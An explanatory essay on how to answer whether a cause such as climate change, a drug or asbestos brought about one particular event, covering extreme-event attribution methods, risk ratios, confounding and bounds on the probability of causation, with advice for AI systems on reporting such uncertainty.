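# How AI systems should answer "did X cause this event?" when the science is probabilistic

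## What a question about one event asks

Causal attribution is the work of deciding whether something that came earlier, such as an exposure, a medicine or a change in the climate, brought about a particular event that has already happened. Courts do it in injury cases, doctors do it when a patient reacts badly to a treatment, and climate scientists do it after floods and heat waves. People also bring such questions to AI systems, often in a line or two and in the hope of a yes or a no. Three examples:

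- Did climate change cause the heat wave in western Europe in June 2026?
- My father handled asbestos at work, and he also smoked. Now he has lung cancer. Was it the asbestos?
- I took a cholesterol drug for three years and now I have diabetes. Did the drug do it?

Good research is relevant to all of these questions, but none of it answers them directly, because researchers get their results by comparing many cases and each user is asking about one.

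According to The Straits Times' *Europe’s heatwave ‘virtually impossible’ without climate change, scientists say* (2026), the World Weather Attribution group of climate scientists found that warming had made night-time temperatures during the week of the heat wave 100 times more likely than two decades earlier. That figure compares how often nights that hot occur in two climates, so it describes a kind of week rather than that particular week. The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, explains that analysts usually estimate the chance of any event at least as extreme as the one that occurred, so their results are no longer directly about the actual event. A researcher asked whether climate change caused Hurricane Sandy might instead address a slightly different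 question that scientists can answer: how much human influence raised the odds of a storm with winds above 65 knots coming ashore in northern New Jersey.

*Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* (Barnes, Masselot and colleagues, 2026) estimated 50,391 heat-related deaths in 854 European cities between June and August 2026, and attributed about two thirds of them, roughly 34,000, to human-caused warming. Nobody can tell from the estimate which deaths those were, so a family asking about one death learns only what share of such deaths the warming accounts for.

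### "Can it?" and "did it?"

Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether X can cause this kind of event, from specific causation, which is whether X caused this particular event. General causation is necessary for specific causation but doesn't establish it. Asbestos can cause lung cancer, for example, but people who were never exposed to asbestos get lung cancer too, so an exposed person's cancer may have had another cause.

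Scientists work almost entirely on general causal questions. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) give a classic example in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for American judges. In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers. Such findings helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but using them to decide what caused one plaintiff's disease is, in the chapter's words, "beyond the limits of epidemiology". In the manual's current edition, Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin (2025) similarly write in *Reference Guide on Toxicology* that toxicological studies alone rarely give direct evidence about one person's disease. They allow exceptions such as carbon monoxide and lead poisoning, where a blood test can come close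 to establishing the cause.

In *Differential Etiology* (2021), a law review article on how experts argue from group data to one patient, Sanders, Faigman and colleagues point out that scientists seldom try to work out which of several possible causes was responsible on one occasion. Scientists mostly want to know what regularly produces an effect, so they study groups to control random variation. An expert who has to say what caused a particular illness therefore usually relies on the same group studies that established general causation.

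Many questions about single events are still easy to answer. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016), a teaching module for law students, contrasts a passenger's broken arm after a car wreck with the same passenger's lung cancer years later. Nobody needs statistics to conclude that the wreck broke the arm, because the break followed at once, people understand how force snaps bone, and there is no other apparent cause. Lung cancer usually takes 20 years or more to appear, so tobacco smoke, radon gas and asbestos could all have contributed. When there are several possible causes and no visible mechanism, as with the cancer, an answer has to rely on probabilities from other people's cases.

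### Four questions about one patient

Some questions about a single person are much harder to answer than others, and the hardest is easy to confuse with similar ones. Dawid and Musio (2021) sort these questions into four kinds in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*. Their example is Juanita, a 55-year-old woman from the lawsuits over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, in which thousands of women claimed that the drug had given them diabetes.

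| Kind of question | In Juanita's case | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | She has started on 80 mg a day. Is she likely to develop diabetes? | Whether she will fall ill |
| Backcasting | She has diabetes. Did she take Lipitor, and how much, for how long? | What she took |
| Decision | She is wondering whether to take it. What should she do? | What would follow from each choice |
| Attribution | She took 80 mg a day for three years and developed diabetes. Was that because of the drug? | No event at all, only the link between two events |

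To make a forecast, one can count how many people like Juanita became diabetic after taking Lipitor. Backcasting starts from the illness and reasons back to the exposure. One can count how many people like her with diabetes had taken Lipitor, or calculate the probability using Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. A decision needs two forecasts, one for taking the drug and one for not taking it. This brings a new difficulty, because people who want a cholesterol drug may already be less healthy than people who don't. All of this can be laborious, but in each case some event has a probability that one can in principle estimate from suitable data.

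Attribution differs from the other questions because Juanita already knows that she took the drug and that she has diabetes, so there is no ordinary missing fact for data to fill in. Backcasting is the question most easily mistaken for attribution, because both involve reasoning from an illness to its past. But a blood test proving that Juanita had taken Lipitor would bring us no closer to knowing whether Lipitor caused her diabetes.

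Even a perfect trial may not show whether a treatment caused one person's outcome. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) describes Ann, who took a medicine and is now healthy. A perfect trial of the medicine would show how many more people recover with it than without it, but Ann might be one of those who would have recovered anyway. The trial can't rule this out because no one can be observed both with and without treatment at the same time.

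### But for X

Answering the question requires a definition of "because." Courts commonly use the but-for test, under which X caused the event if the event would not have happened without X. By that test, Lipitor caused Juanita's diabetes if she would not have developed it without the drug.

The test compares the actual world with an imagined one that lacks X. People have to choose this comparison world, which statisticians call the counterfactual. It could be one in which Juanita takes no Lipitor at all, takes 40 mg instead of 80, or stops after two years instead of three. Dawid and Musio note that each choice gives a different comparison, and the answers may differ. People must also specify the outcome, because diabetes at any time in her life is a different outcome from diabetes within a year of stopping the drug. For the heat wave, the figure of 100 comes from a comparison with the climate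 of two decades ago, which human activity had already warmed. A comparison with the preindustrial climate would produce a different number, and a user who asks about "climate change" probably has that comparison in mind.

The choice of comparison world sometimes decides the whole case. Several American states sued the tobacco companies for the extra health costs of smoking, arguing that the companies should have published what they knew about its dangers. But if they had, as the statisticians Dawid and Musio observe, many people would have given up smoking and lived longer, and so might have cost the health services more. The claim only makes sense if the comparison is with a world where people live exactly as long as they really did, but in better health. Dawid and Musio call such choices "a matter of imagination rather than science" and see no right answer independent of the purpose of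 the question. A useful answer therefore specifies its comparison world, because otherwise readers will supply their own.

In some cases, the but-for test gives a result that almost nobody accepts. Gold and colleagues use the standard illustration, in which two campers carelessly start separate fires that merge and destroy a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the test, since the house would have burned without it. American law makes an exception here and treats both fires as causes. The same exception can matter when a person has received a harmful dose of poison from each of two polluters.

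### Risk ratio and fraction of risk

The comparison between the two worlds usually reaches the public as one of two numbers. Suppose that 4% of people exposed to X develop a disease, and that 1% of them would have developed it without X. The risk ratio is the chance with X divided by the chance without it, here 4. (Weather scientists also say probability ratio.) The fraction of risk is the share of the chance that X adds:

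fraction of risk = (4% − 1%) / 4% = 1 − 1/4 = 75%

If four cases occur among every 100 people exposed, and one would have occurred anyway, then three-quarters of the cases are attributable to the exposure. Climate scientists call this share the fraction of attributable risk, and epidemiologists call it the attributable fraction. It equals 1 minus 1/(risk ratio).

The 75% may differ from the probability that X caused the disease in any one of the four patients. X may have prevented some cases while causing others, in which case the difference in totals understates how many it caused. The patient may also differ from the group that supplied the percentages. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) likewise treats the fraction as a scaled measure of X's effect, which can be read as the probability that X was the cause only under extra assumptions.

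The fraction also makes large differences in risk look small as it approaches 100%. A risk ratio of 10 gives 90%, and a risk ratio of 100 gives only 99%. Fractions for different causes also don't have to add up to 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use invented rates of head and neck cancer, per 100,000 people per year: 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the differences are all causal, removing smoking would lower the rate among people who do both from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Removing drinking instead would lower it from 12 to 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. The total is 142% because some of the cancers required both smoking and drinking, and the sum counts them twice.

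Even if smoking accounts for 90% of lung cancers among people like the man who was exposed to asbestos, asbestos may account for more than the other 10%. Rothman and Greenland report that scientists overlooked this in the 1970s, when they disputed a high estimate of work-related cancer by adding up the shares for smoking, diet and alcohol and pointing to how little was left over.

### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

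The double counting happens because causes work in combination. A cause is necessary if the event would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it is enough on its own to bring the event about. Rothman and Greenland imagine somebody with poor balance from an old head injury who slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury, the ice, the shoes and the missing handrail may each have been necessary to that fall, but only the complete set of causes was sufficient.

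A cause can be necessary in one case without being necessary in general. Nonsmokers get lung cancer, so smoking is not necessary for the disease in general, but it may still have been necessary for one man's lung cancer. The but-for test concerns necessity in the particular case. If X passes, it is *a* cause of the event, and there can be any number of others. When a user asks whether asbestos was "the" cause, there may be no single cause.

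The National Academies describe a record heat wave under a stalled area of high pressure, which brings heat with or without global warming. Both the stalled weather and the warming may have been necessary to reach the record temperature. The warming can't have been sufficient, because it is present all the time and such extreme heat is still rare. Similarly, in the small example, 96 of every 100 people exposed to X stay well, so X is nowhere near sufficient, even though most of the four who fall ill might have stayed well without it.

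### What makes a stated probability a good one

Attribution is rarely certain, so an honest answer will often contain a probability. The standard way to judge whether someone's probabilities deserve trust is to check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster has announced a 70% chance of rain on 200 days. Her 70% forecasts are well calibrated if it rained on about 140 of those days, but overconfident about rain if it rained on only 100. A single dry day after a 70% forecast shows very little, because three in ten such days should be dry.

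In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Still, people can check the forecaster's calibration by counting hits and misses, because by evening everybody knows whether it rained. They can't check an AI system this way when it puts the chance that Lipitor caused Juanita's diabetes at 70%. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023), which works through the case of a vaccinated man who developed an inflammation of the heart muscle, explains that nobody can observe what would have happened without the exposure, or the fact of causation itself.

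## Estimating the chance of an event with and without the cause

To calculate a risk ratio, researchers estimate p1, the chance of the event with X, and p0, its chance without X. Climate scientists, for example, can estimate p0 by simulating a planet without human emissions.

The method is little more than twenty years old. *Q&A* (Tandon, 2024), a guide for the climate news site Carbon Brief, traces it to January 2003, when the Thames was rising toward the kitchen door of the Oxford climate scientist Myles Allen. Someone from Britain's weather service said on the radio that it was impossible to attribute that flood to past emissions. Allen wrote a commentary for *Nature* asking whether it would always be impossible or was only impossible for now.

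### The European heat wave of 2003

The summer of 2003 was the hottest on record in central and western Europe, with an estimated 20,000 excess deaths. *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004), the first formal attribution study of a weather event, estimated how much human influence had raised the risk of such a summer.

They first defined the event as a summer with an average temperature, over a large part of Europe, more than 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average. Only 2003 had passed that threshold since records began in 1851. They then used a climate model to simulate two worlds, one with the climate of 2003 and one in which only natural influences, such as the sun and volcanoes, had acted on the climate. Weather is chaotic, so repeated runs of the same model produce different summers, some above the threshold and some below it. According to Tandon,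 the researchers counted how often summers in each world crossed the threshold and compared the counts.

Stott and colleagues concluded that human influence had "very likely" (with more than 90% confidence) at least doubled the risk. Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives the study's risk ratio as 4 (range 2 to 10). The fraction of risk attributable to human influence is therefore 75% (range 50% to 90%).

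The conclusion contains two kinds of probability that are easy to confuse. The doubling describes the weather, and the 90% describes how sure the researchers were of the doubling. In 2016 the National Academies illustrated the danger with an invented study in which the estimated fraction of risk is 80%, with a confidence interval from 10% to 95%. That interval corresponds to risk ratios from about 1.1 to 20. Someone who hears only "80%" will probably think the scientists are fairly sure of a large effect, when they know very little about its size.

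The result also didn't persuade everybody that scientists could explain single events. Three years later, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, still wrote in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) that individual extreme events "cannot be attributed to external influences", although a change in their probability might be. This view was compatible with the study of the 2003 summer, because the study was about all summers above the 1.6°C threshold.

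### From a definition to a ratio

Researchers have since turned the method into a routine. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) describes the eight steps used by World Weather Attribution, the group that studied the June 2026 heat wave. The group chooses which disasters to study, defines the event, looks for a trend in observations, and tests its climate models. It then compares the models' two worlds, combines the results into a ratio, looks at who was vulnerable, and explains the results to the public.

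Researchers define the event as weather that reaches a chosen threshold. For the 2016 floods on the Seine, they used the heaviest three-day rainfall between April and June, averaged over the river basin. They set the threshold at the amount that actually fell and estimated the chance of rain at least that heavy. They don't estimate the chance of the exact storm because each event is unique and so has a probability very close to zero (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021, *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution*).

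The simplest way to use observations is to count, as the Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* does for London's Heathrow airport. The temperature there exceeded 35°C in one of the 32 years from 1960 to 1991 and in six of the 33 years from 1992 to 2024. The chance rose from about 3% to 18%, a ratio of nearly 6. But one more hot year in the earlier period would have halved the ratio, so counting is unreliable when events are this rare.

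Researchers get more out of the same record by fitting a curve to every year's maximum, including the unremarkable years, and letting the curve move as the planet warms. For heat, Philip and colleagues assume that the curve slides upward without changing shape:

position of the curve = μ₀ + αT

Here T is the global average temperature, smoothed over four years, and α is how many degrees local extremes rise for each degree of global warming. At Heathrow α is about 5. After fitting the curve, researchers can read off the chance of passing the threshold at today's T and at an earlier year's T. The Royal Statistical Society puts the chance of exceeding 35°C at 4.5% in 1975 and 41.5% in 2025, a ratio of about 9. This is higher than the ratio from counting partly because it compares two single years, while the counts average over decades in which the climate was already changing.

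For rain, researchers usually assume that amounts grow by a percentage, because warmer air can hold more moisture. Philip and colleagues report that rain like the one that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016 had become 2.8 times as likely since 1900, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 3.8. The fraction of risk is therefore 64%, with a range from 41% to 74%. Such rain was still very unusual, with a return period (the average wait between such events) of about 500 years.

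The curve has to describe weather that has hardly ever happened, so the result depends heavily on the curve's assumptions. In 2018, a day in the Dutch town of De Bilt was far hotter than the upper limit of the curve fitted for 1900. Taken literally, the curve implies that p0 was zero and the ratio was infinite. Philip and colleagues don't trust the curve that far, and prefer to say that the event was extremely unlikely around 1900. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues also accept "virtually impossible", the phrase in the headline about the June 2026 heat wave.

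Li and Castro-Camilo (2025), in *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution*, tested a widely used statistical model that assumes extreme rain in one place remains strongly associated with extreme rain nearby, however extreme the rain gets. In real weather, this association often weakens as the rain gets more extreme. When they applied this model and two others to rainfall from climate simulations of Europe and the United States, the widely used one tended to give inflated attribution results. In their tests with artificial data, modeling the association between places correctly mattered more than modeling the rainfall at each place correctly.

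Poor records can also create a false trend. The temperature series for Bikaner in India is missing about 30% of its data from the 1970s but is almost complete for recent years. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues calculate that this difference alone makes extremes look about 1.4 times as frequent now as they were then.

Even a real trend doesn't show what caused it, so researchers use climate models to simulate a world without human emissions. They first check whether a model can produce this kind of weather, whether its extremes have realistic statistics, and, as far as they can, whether those extremes arise for the right reasons. For small-scale extremes, van Oldenborgh and colleagues often have to discard half the models. One family of models produced desert temperatures well above 70°C, and a large group seemed unable to produce more than 200 to 300 millimeters of rain in a day. The researchers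 run the remaining models with and without human emissions, or compare the simulated present with the simulated late 19th century, and use each model to calculate the ratio of the event's probabilities in the two cases.

If the models and the observations broadly agree, the researchers average them, giving more weight to the more precise results. If they disagree badly, the researchers may be unable to give an answer. In the region hit by the European storm Friederike in January 2018, observations showed a strong decline in such storm winds while the models showed a slight increase, so the researchers made no attribution statement.

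Researchers still disagree about how to do the averaging. Haufs, Bücher and Schröter (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution*, argue that World Weather Attribution's current method exaggerates the uncertainty. In their example, three imaginary climate models each have a best estimate of 5 and an interval from 4 to 15. Three independent results that agree should leave us more certain than one, but the method's combined interval is no narrower. When the method then merges models with observations, it makes the variance twice as large as it should be in the simplest case, which widens the interval by about 40%. In their tests on artificial data with a known answer, the corrected methods did substantially better.

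The choice of method can change the main finding. The estimated human influence on the rain that Storm Boris brought to central Europe in September 2024 is statistically significant with the corrected methods but not with the original one. A result that isn't significant therefore doesn't show that climate change had no effect. Philip and colleagues likewise note that the chance of an event may have changed before any trend in the observations stands out from the noise.

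The result is usually stated as "X times more likely, with a 95% confidence interval of Y to Z", but the public often hears it without the interval. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues learned not to write "at least" before the lower end of an interval, because journalists almost always dropped those words and reported the lower end as the most likely value.

### Two verdicts on the Russian heat wave

In 2010 western Russia had by far its warmest July on record. Carbon Brief's *New Russian heatwave study solves climate conundrum* describes the immediate trigger, a mass of high-pressure air that stayed over the country for July and much of August and diverted the summer storms. About 55,000 people died. The following year, one group of scientists concluded that the heat wave was "mainly natural in origin". A second group estimated an 80% probability that the record would not have occurred without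 recent warming, and said that this contradicted the first group.

In *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (2012), Otto, Massey and colleagues showed that both groups could be right. They ran a climate model on volunteers' computers, 1,600 times for the 1960s and 1,200 times for the 2000s. A heat wave as severe as that of 2010 came once every 99 years in the simulated 1960s and once every 33 years in the simulated 2000s. The risk ratio is therefore 3, and the fraction of the risk due to the warming is 67%.

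In the same simulations, a heat wave that came once every 33 years was about 1°C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s. The actual heat wave was more than 5°C above normal, so warming contributed less than a fifth of the extra heat. The first group had asked about the size of the heat wave and the second about the chance of a record.

A simple calculation shows how 1°C can change the odds so much. Suppose July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the whole curve then moves up by 1°C.

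| Threshold, compared with the old average | Chance before warming | Chance after warming | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C above | 6.7% | 15.9% | 2.4 |
| 5°C above | 0.62% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| 7°C above | 0.023% | 0.135% | 5.8 |

Warming adds the same amount of heat in every row, but the ratio grows with the threshold because the curve falls toward zero so quickly in its tail. A larger ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that warming added more heat.

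Otto and colleagues call their numbers illustrative. Their model ran 3°C too hot, and the result depends on how they corrected for that. They also compared two decades, which shows the effect of the warming between them but doesn't by itself show what caused the warming. Still, their separate analysis of observed temperatures gave a similar ratio, between three and four.

The more useful comparison depends on what the user needs to know. The National Academies suggest that frequency matters more when crossing a fixed temperature causes the damage, such as a ruined crop. An engineer designing a structure to survive a once-in-a-century event needs to know how severe that event has become. Someone who asks an AI system whether climate change "caused" the Russian heat wave probably hasn't thought about this distinction, so an answer that gives only one of the two numbers can easily mislead them.

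### What counts as the event

Researchers can also reach different answers by measuring different things. According to the National Academies, studies of the California drought of the 2010s tended to find no discernible human influence when they looked only at the lack of rain, but tended to find one when they also counted high temperatures, which dry out the land by increasing evaporation. Accurate quotes could therefore give a user opposite impressions of the drought, depending on which studies they came from.

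The ratio also depends on the area and number of days used to define the event. Averaging over a continent and a whole season smooths out much of the natural variation but leaves most of the warming trend, so the ratio goes up. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues note that the ratio for the 2003 heat wave is higher when the event is defined as the whole summer across Europe than when it is defined as the hottest ten days in a few particular places, even though those days did the most harm.

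Estimating climate change's share of the deaths, rather than its effect on the chance of the hot summer, can give yet another answer. In a later study of the same summer, which Tandon describes, researchers attributed 64 of an estimated 315 heat deaths in London to climate change. That is about 20%, far below the 75% for the European summer as a whole. The two figures don't conflict, because the 75% is about how often Europe has such a summer, while the 20% is about how many more Londoners die when the city is somewhat hotter.

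Sometimes the event people care about is caused mostly by something other than the weather. São Paulo ran short of water in 2014 and 2015, and many people blamed climate change. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues report that climate change was not a major cause. The city's population had grown by roughly 20% in 20 years, water use per person had grown even faster, and the supply system had not kept up.

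World Weather Attribution tries to choose the event definition closest to what hurt people, among those its models can represent. This is sensible but leaves room for judgment. The National Academies recommend checking whether similar definitions give similar results. If a small change to the region or the dates changes the conclusion, the conclusion isn't very reliable.

### Which events scientists can attribute

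In July 2026 the National Academies published a new assessment of the field, ten years after their first. The accompanying news release, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), says confidence is highest for extreme heat and cold and for other events that depend strongly on a warmer atmosphere, such as large-scale heavy rain. Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026) quotes the report as finding that human-caused change has "a direct and well-understood impact" on extreme heat and rainfall.

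The report ranks event types in a chart, which VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather* summarizes:

| Place in the ranking | Kind of event |
|---|---|
| Top | Extreme heat |
| Next | Extreme cold, large-scale heavy rain |
| Middle | Drought, tropical cyclones, wildfires |
| Lower | Extreme snow and ice, storms that form outside the tropics |
| Bottom | Thunderstorms, tornadoes and other severe convective storms |

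Scientists can have low confidence about a specific event even when its type ranks in the middle. According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the report still finds low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes or wildfires to climate change, despite significant advances on tropical cyclones. Thunderstorms and tornadoes rank last because most global climate models are too coarse to simulate them.

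The chart has one scale for how well scientists understand the effect of climate change on a type of event, and another for their confidence in attributing specific events of that type. This is close to the distinction between general and specific causation.

In much of the Global South, weather records are short or patchy and climate models perform worse, which lowers confidence in attributing many events there.

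Some scientists think the report is too cautious. Mann (2026), in *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change*, argues that warming weakens the summer jet stream, the high-altitude wind that steers weather systems, so hot or wet weather gets stuck in place more often. He and his colleagues found that over half a century, the conditions for this had gone from occurring about once each summer to about three times. Because current models reproduce the effect poorly, Mann thinks standard studies almost certainly underestimate human influence on persistent summer extremes, including the heat waves of 2003 and 2010. The report says nobody has yet definitively tied these jet-stream changes to human-caused warming. Mann is defending his own research, but his argument points to a real weakness in the method, since averaging models can't correct for a process they all omit.

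### Risk ratios from groups of people

Epidemiologists usually can't simulate what would have happened to a person without an exposure, so they estimate it from other people. In a cohort study, they follow exposed and unexposed people and divide the disease rate in the exposed group by the rate in the unexposed group. In a case-control study, they start with people who have the disease and compare their past exposures with those of similar people without the disease. This gives an odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio when the disease is rare.

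Both designs work only if the exposed people, without the exposure, would have had the same disease rate as the unexposed people. Confounding occurs when this fails because the groups differ in something else that affects the disease. Suppose factory workers are exposed to a harmless chemical, and 10% of smokers and 1% of nonsmokers get lung cancer over a lifetime. Of 1,000 factory workers, 600 smoke, so 64 of them get lung cancer. Of 1,000 people who work elsewhere, 300 smoke, so 37 get it. The risk ratio is 1.7, and the fraction of risk due to the chemical appears to be 42% when it is actually zero.

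Comparing smokers with smokers and nonsmokers with nonsmokers brings the ratio back to 1. But researchers can adjust only for things they have measured. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the exposure at random, which is possible for a cholesterol drug but not for asbestos.

When a climate scientist runs a model with and without emissions, confounding is not a problem because the emissions are the only difference between the two runs, but the model may be wrong. Climate scientists who use observations have to deal with confounding, as epidemiologists do. The ratios for Heathrow, for example, measure human influence only if nothing else changed the temperature there.

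In India, many models show a strong rise in the temperature of the year's hottest afternoon, but observations show no trend. Philip and colleagues explain that air pollution and the spread of irrigation have held temperatures down. Someone who simply compared past and present temperatures would conclude that greenhouse gases had no effect, when pollution and irrigation had offset it. The decline in European windstorms has a similar explanation. The land surface seems to have become rougher, which slows the wind, and this appears to have had a much larger effect than climate change.

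### What an AI system should look up

An AI system with a search tool should start by looking for a study of the event itself. Carbon Brief keeps a map of published attribution studies. World Weather Attribution posts rapid studies on its website within days or weeks of an event. Its method has been peer reviewed, but outside scientists have not yet reviewed the individual results when they are posted. ClimaMeter publishes initial results within hours. It looks for past weather with a similar pattern of air circulation and estimates how the intensity has changed, so its results are closer to the storyline approach, which takes the weather pattern as given, than to a risk ratio.

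To answer well, the system needs the ratio, the threshold, the region and dates, the comparison world, and the confidence interval. It should also check whether the researchers studied what the user is asking about. A user who asks about a flood may get a ratio for rainfall, which leaves out dams, drainage and building on the floodplain. If two studies seem to disagree, the system should first check whether they measured the same thing. That check would have resolved most of the dispute in the Russian case.

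Many events have not been studied, and the system should say so when that is the case and report what scientists know about that type of event in that region. Philip and colleagues treat it as established that warming makes hot extremes hotter in most regions, so for a heat wave the system can usually state the direction of the effect, even if nobody has calculated its size. For a tornado, it should say that scientists have little ability to attribute individual tornadoes, and that the lack of a study is not evidence for or against an effect of warming.

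An AI system should not substitute a ratio from a similar event for a missing estimate. The ratio depends on the threshold, the area and the local climate, so a figure for one heat wave can be far off for another. The system also should not use the share of past studies that found an effect. According to Tandon, climate change had made about three-quarters of the extremes in published studies more intense or more likely, but this doesn't mean a new event has a 75% chance of having been affected, because researchers don't pick events at random. As van Oldenborgh and colleagues point out, they study an event most often when they already suspect a link, and events that warming has made rare seldom occur, so they are seldom studied. For example, England used to have occasional spring floods from melting snow, and nobody has published an attribution study showing that they have become less common.

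A system that can run code could also download a long temperature record and fit the curve itself. World Weather Attribution sometimes does something similar when no climate model is good enough, and publishes the observational result alone as a "quick-look" analysis. An AI system could reasonably do the same and use the same label, as long as it tells the user that it has measured a change in the odds but hasn't shown what caused the change.

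## From a fraction of risk to a probability about one case

Once researchers have estimated the chance of an event with and without X, an AI system can easily calculate the fraction of risk attributable to X. This fraction describes a group. A patient who asks whether a drug caused their illness wants the probability of causation, which is the probability that they would not have fallen ill without the drug, given that they took it and did fall ill. The two numbers are equal only under assumptions that are hard to test, so a fraction of 75% does not always mean there is a 75% chance that the drug caused this patient's illness.

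### Two outcomes for every person

To define the probability of causation precisely, statisticians give every person two outcomes, one with X and one without. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, write these as R₁ and R₀, where 1 means that the event happens and 0 means that it doesn't. In this notation,

probability of causation = Pr(R₀ = 0, given that X occurred and R₁ = 1)

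There are four possible kinds of people:

| Kind of person | With X | Without X |
|---|---|---|
| Event either way | Event | Event |
| X causes the event | Event | No event |
| X prevents the event | No event | Event |
| No event either way | No event | No event |

If someone took a drug and fell ill, either the drug made them ill or they would have fallen ill anyway. The probability of causation is the share of such patients whom the drug made ill.

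No study, however large, can count them, because we see only one of the two outcomes for each person. Bayesian methods don't solve this. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2016), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, point out that data can establish the overall risk with X and the overall risk without it. But how the two outcomes pair up within individuals still depends as much on the analyst's initial guess as it did before, however much data comes in.

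The probability of causation can be high even when the harm was very unlikely. In *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, the vaccinated man with inflamed heart muscle had a risk of about 3 in 10,000 of developing the condition after his injection. But the probability that the vaccine caused it is at least 97%, because so few people like him develop the condition without the vaccine. An AI system should give the 3 in 10,000 to someone deciding whether to get vaccinated and the 97% to someone who is already ill and wants to know why, because mixing them up would badly mislead either person.

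### How far the data can go

The two overall risks still rule out many possibilities. Suppose that 80% of people have the event with X and 50% would have it without X. Out of 100 people, let x be the number for whom X causes the event. Subtraction fills in the rest of the table:

| | Event without X | No event without X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event with X** | 80 − x | x | 80 |
| **No event with X** | x − 30 | 50 − x | 20 |
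| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both x − 30 and 50 − x are numbers of people, so neither can be negative, and x must be between 30 and 50. X therefore caused the event for between 30 and 50 of the 80 people who had it, and the probability of causation is between 37.5% and 62.5%. More precise estimates of the same two risks would not narrow this interval.

The same steps work for any pair of risks. Write p1 for the chance with X, p0 for the chance without it, and RR for the risk ratio p1/p0. Then x/p1, the probability of causation, has these bounds:

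- It is at least max(0, 1 − 1/RR), which is the fraction of risk, or zero if the fraction is negative.
- It is at most min(1, (1 − p0)/p1), which is the chance of no event without X divided by the chance of the event with X, or 100% if that is smaller.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed that nobody can improve on these bounds without more information or stronger assumptions.

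The interval is much wider for a rarer event. Suppose that 3% of people get a disease with X and 2% get it without X. The fraction of risk is 33%, and the upper bound is 100%, because 98% divided by 3% is more than 1. Two imaginary towns, each with 100 people, show how both ends of the interval are possible. In Northtown, two people would get the disease regardless, and X gives it to one more. In Southtown, X gives the disease to three people and protects two others from it. A perfect trial in either town would find a risk of 3% with X and 2% without it. But X caused the disease in only one of Northtown's three exposed patients, and in all three of Southtown's.

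The upper bound drops below 100% only when p0 and p1 add up to more than 100%. Most diseases and extreme weather events are too rare for that, so the fraction of risk gives only the minimum probability of causation. For these events, a risk ratio above 2 implies a probability of causation above 50%, but a lower ratio doesn't rule that out, which matters for courts that use the doubling-of-risk rule. In the two towns, the ratio is 1.5, and the probability could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. A ratio below 2 rules out "more likely than not" only when the event is very common. With risks of 90% and 60%, for example, the probability of causation is between 33% and 44%.

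Dawid and colleagues end by sympathizing with a judge who has to rule on the balance of probabilities when the best available answer is that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Facts about the particular case can sometimes narrow such an interval. Without such facts, an AI system that gives a single number from the interval adds precision that the evidence doesn't support.

### When the floor is really a floor

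Even the lower bound depends on assuming that the case resembles the people in the study and that there is no confounding, either in the study or for the person asking.

Dawid and colleagues imagine a large randomized trial in which 30% of headaches go away with aspirin and 12% go away without it. Ann takes aspirin and her headache goes away, so the probability that the aspirin cured her is between 60% and 100%. Ann can reasonably apply these figures to herself, because she knew how bad her headache was before she decided to take anything. An onlooker who knows only that she took aspirin might suspect that her headache was unusually bad. That would make recovery less likely with or without the drug, so from the onlooker's position the trial's percentages may not apply to her. An AI system is usually in the same position, because users mention taking a drug without explaining why, so it is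 often worth asking them the reason.

Confounding in the data can make the whole interval wrong. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* gives an invented example in which X harms half of the population and protects the other half:

| | Share exposed to X | Event with X | Event without X |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whom X tends to harm | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| People whom X tends to protect | 20% | 20% | 80% |

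Researchers who don't know about the two groups find that 68% of both exposed and unexposed people have the event. The ratio is 1, and the usual formula puts the probability of causation between 0% and 47%. The correct interval is 71% to 100%, because about 94% of the exposed people who have the event come from the group that X tends to harm. Confounding can also make the lower bound too high. The harmless factory chemical in the previous section had an apparent fraction of 42%, but the true probability of causation was zero.

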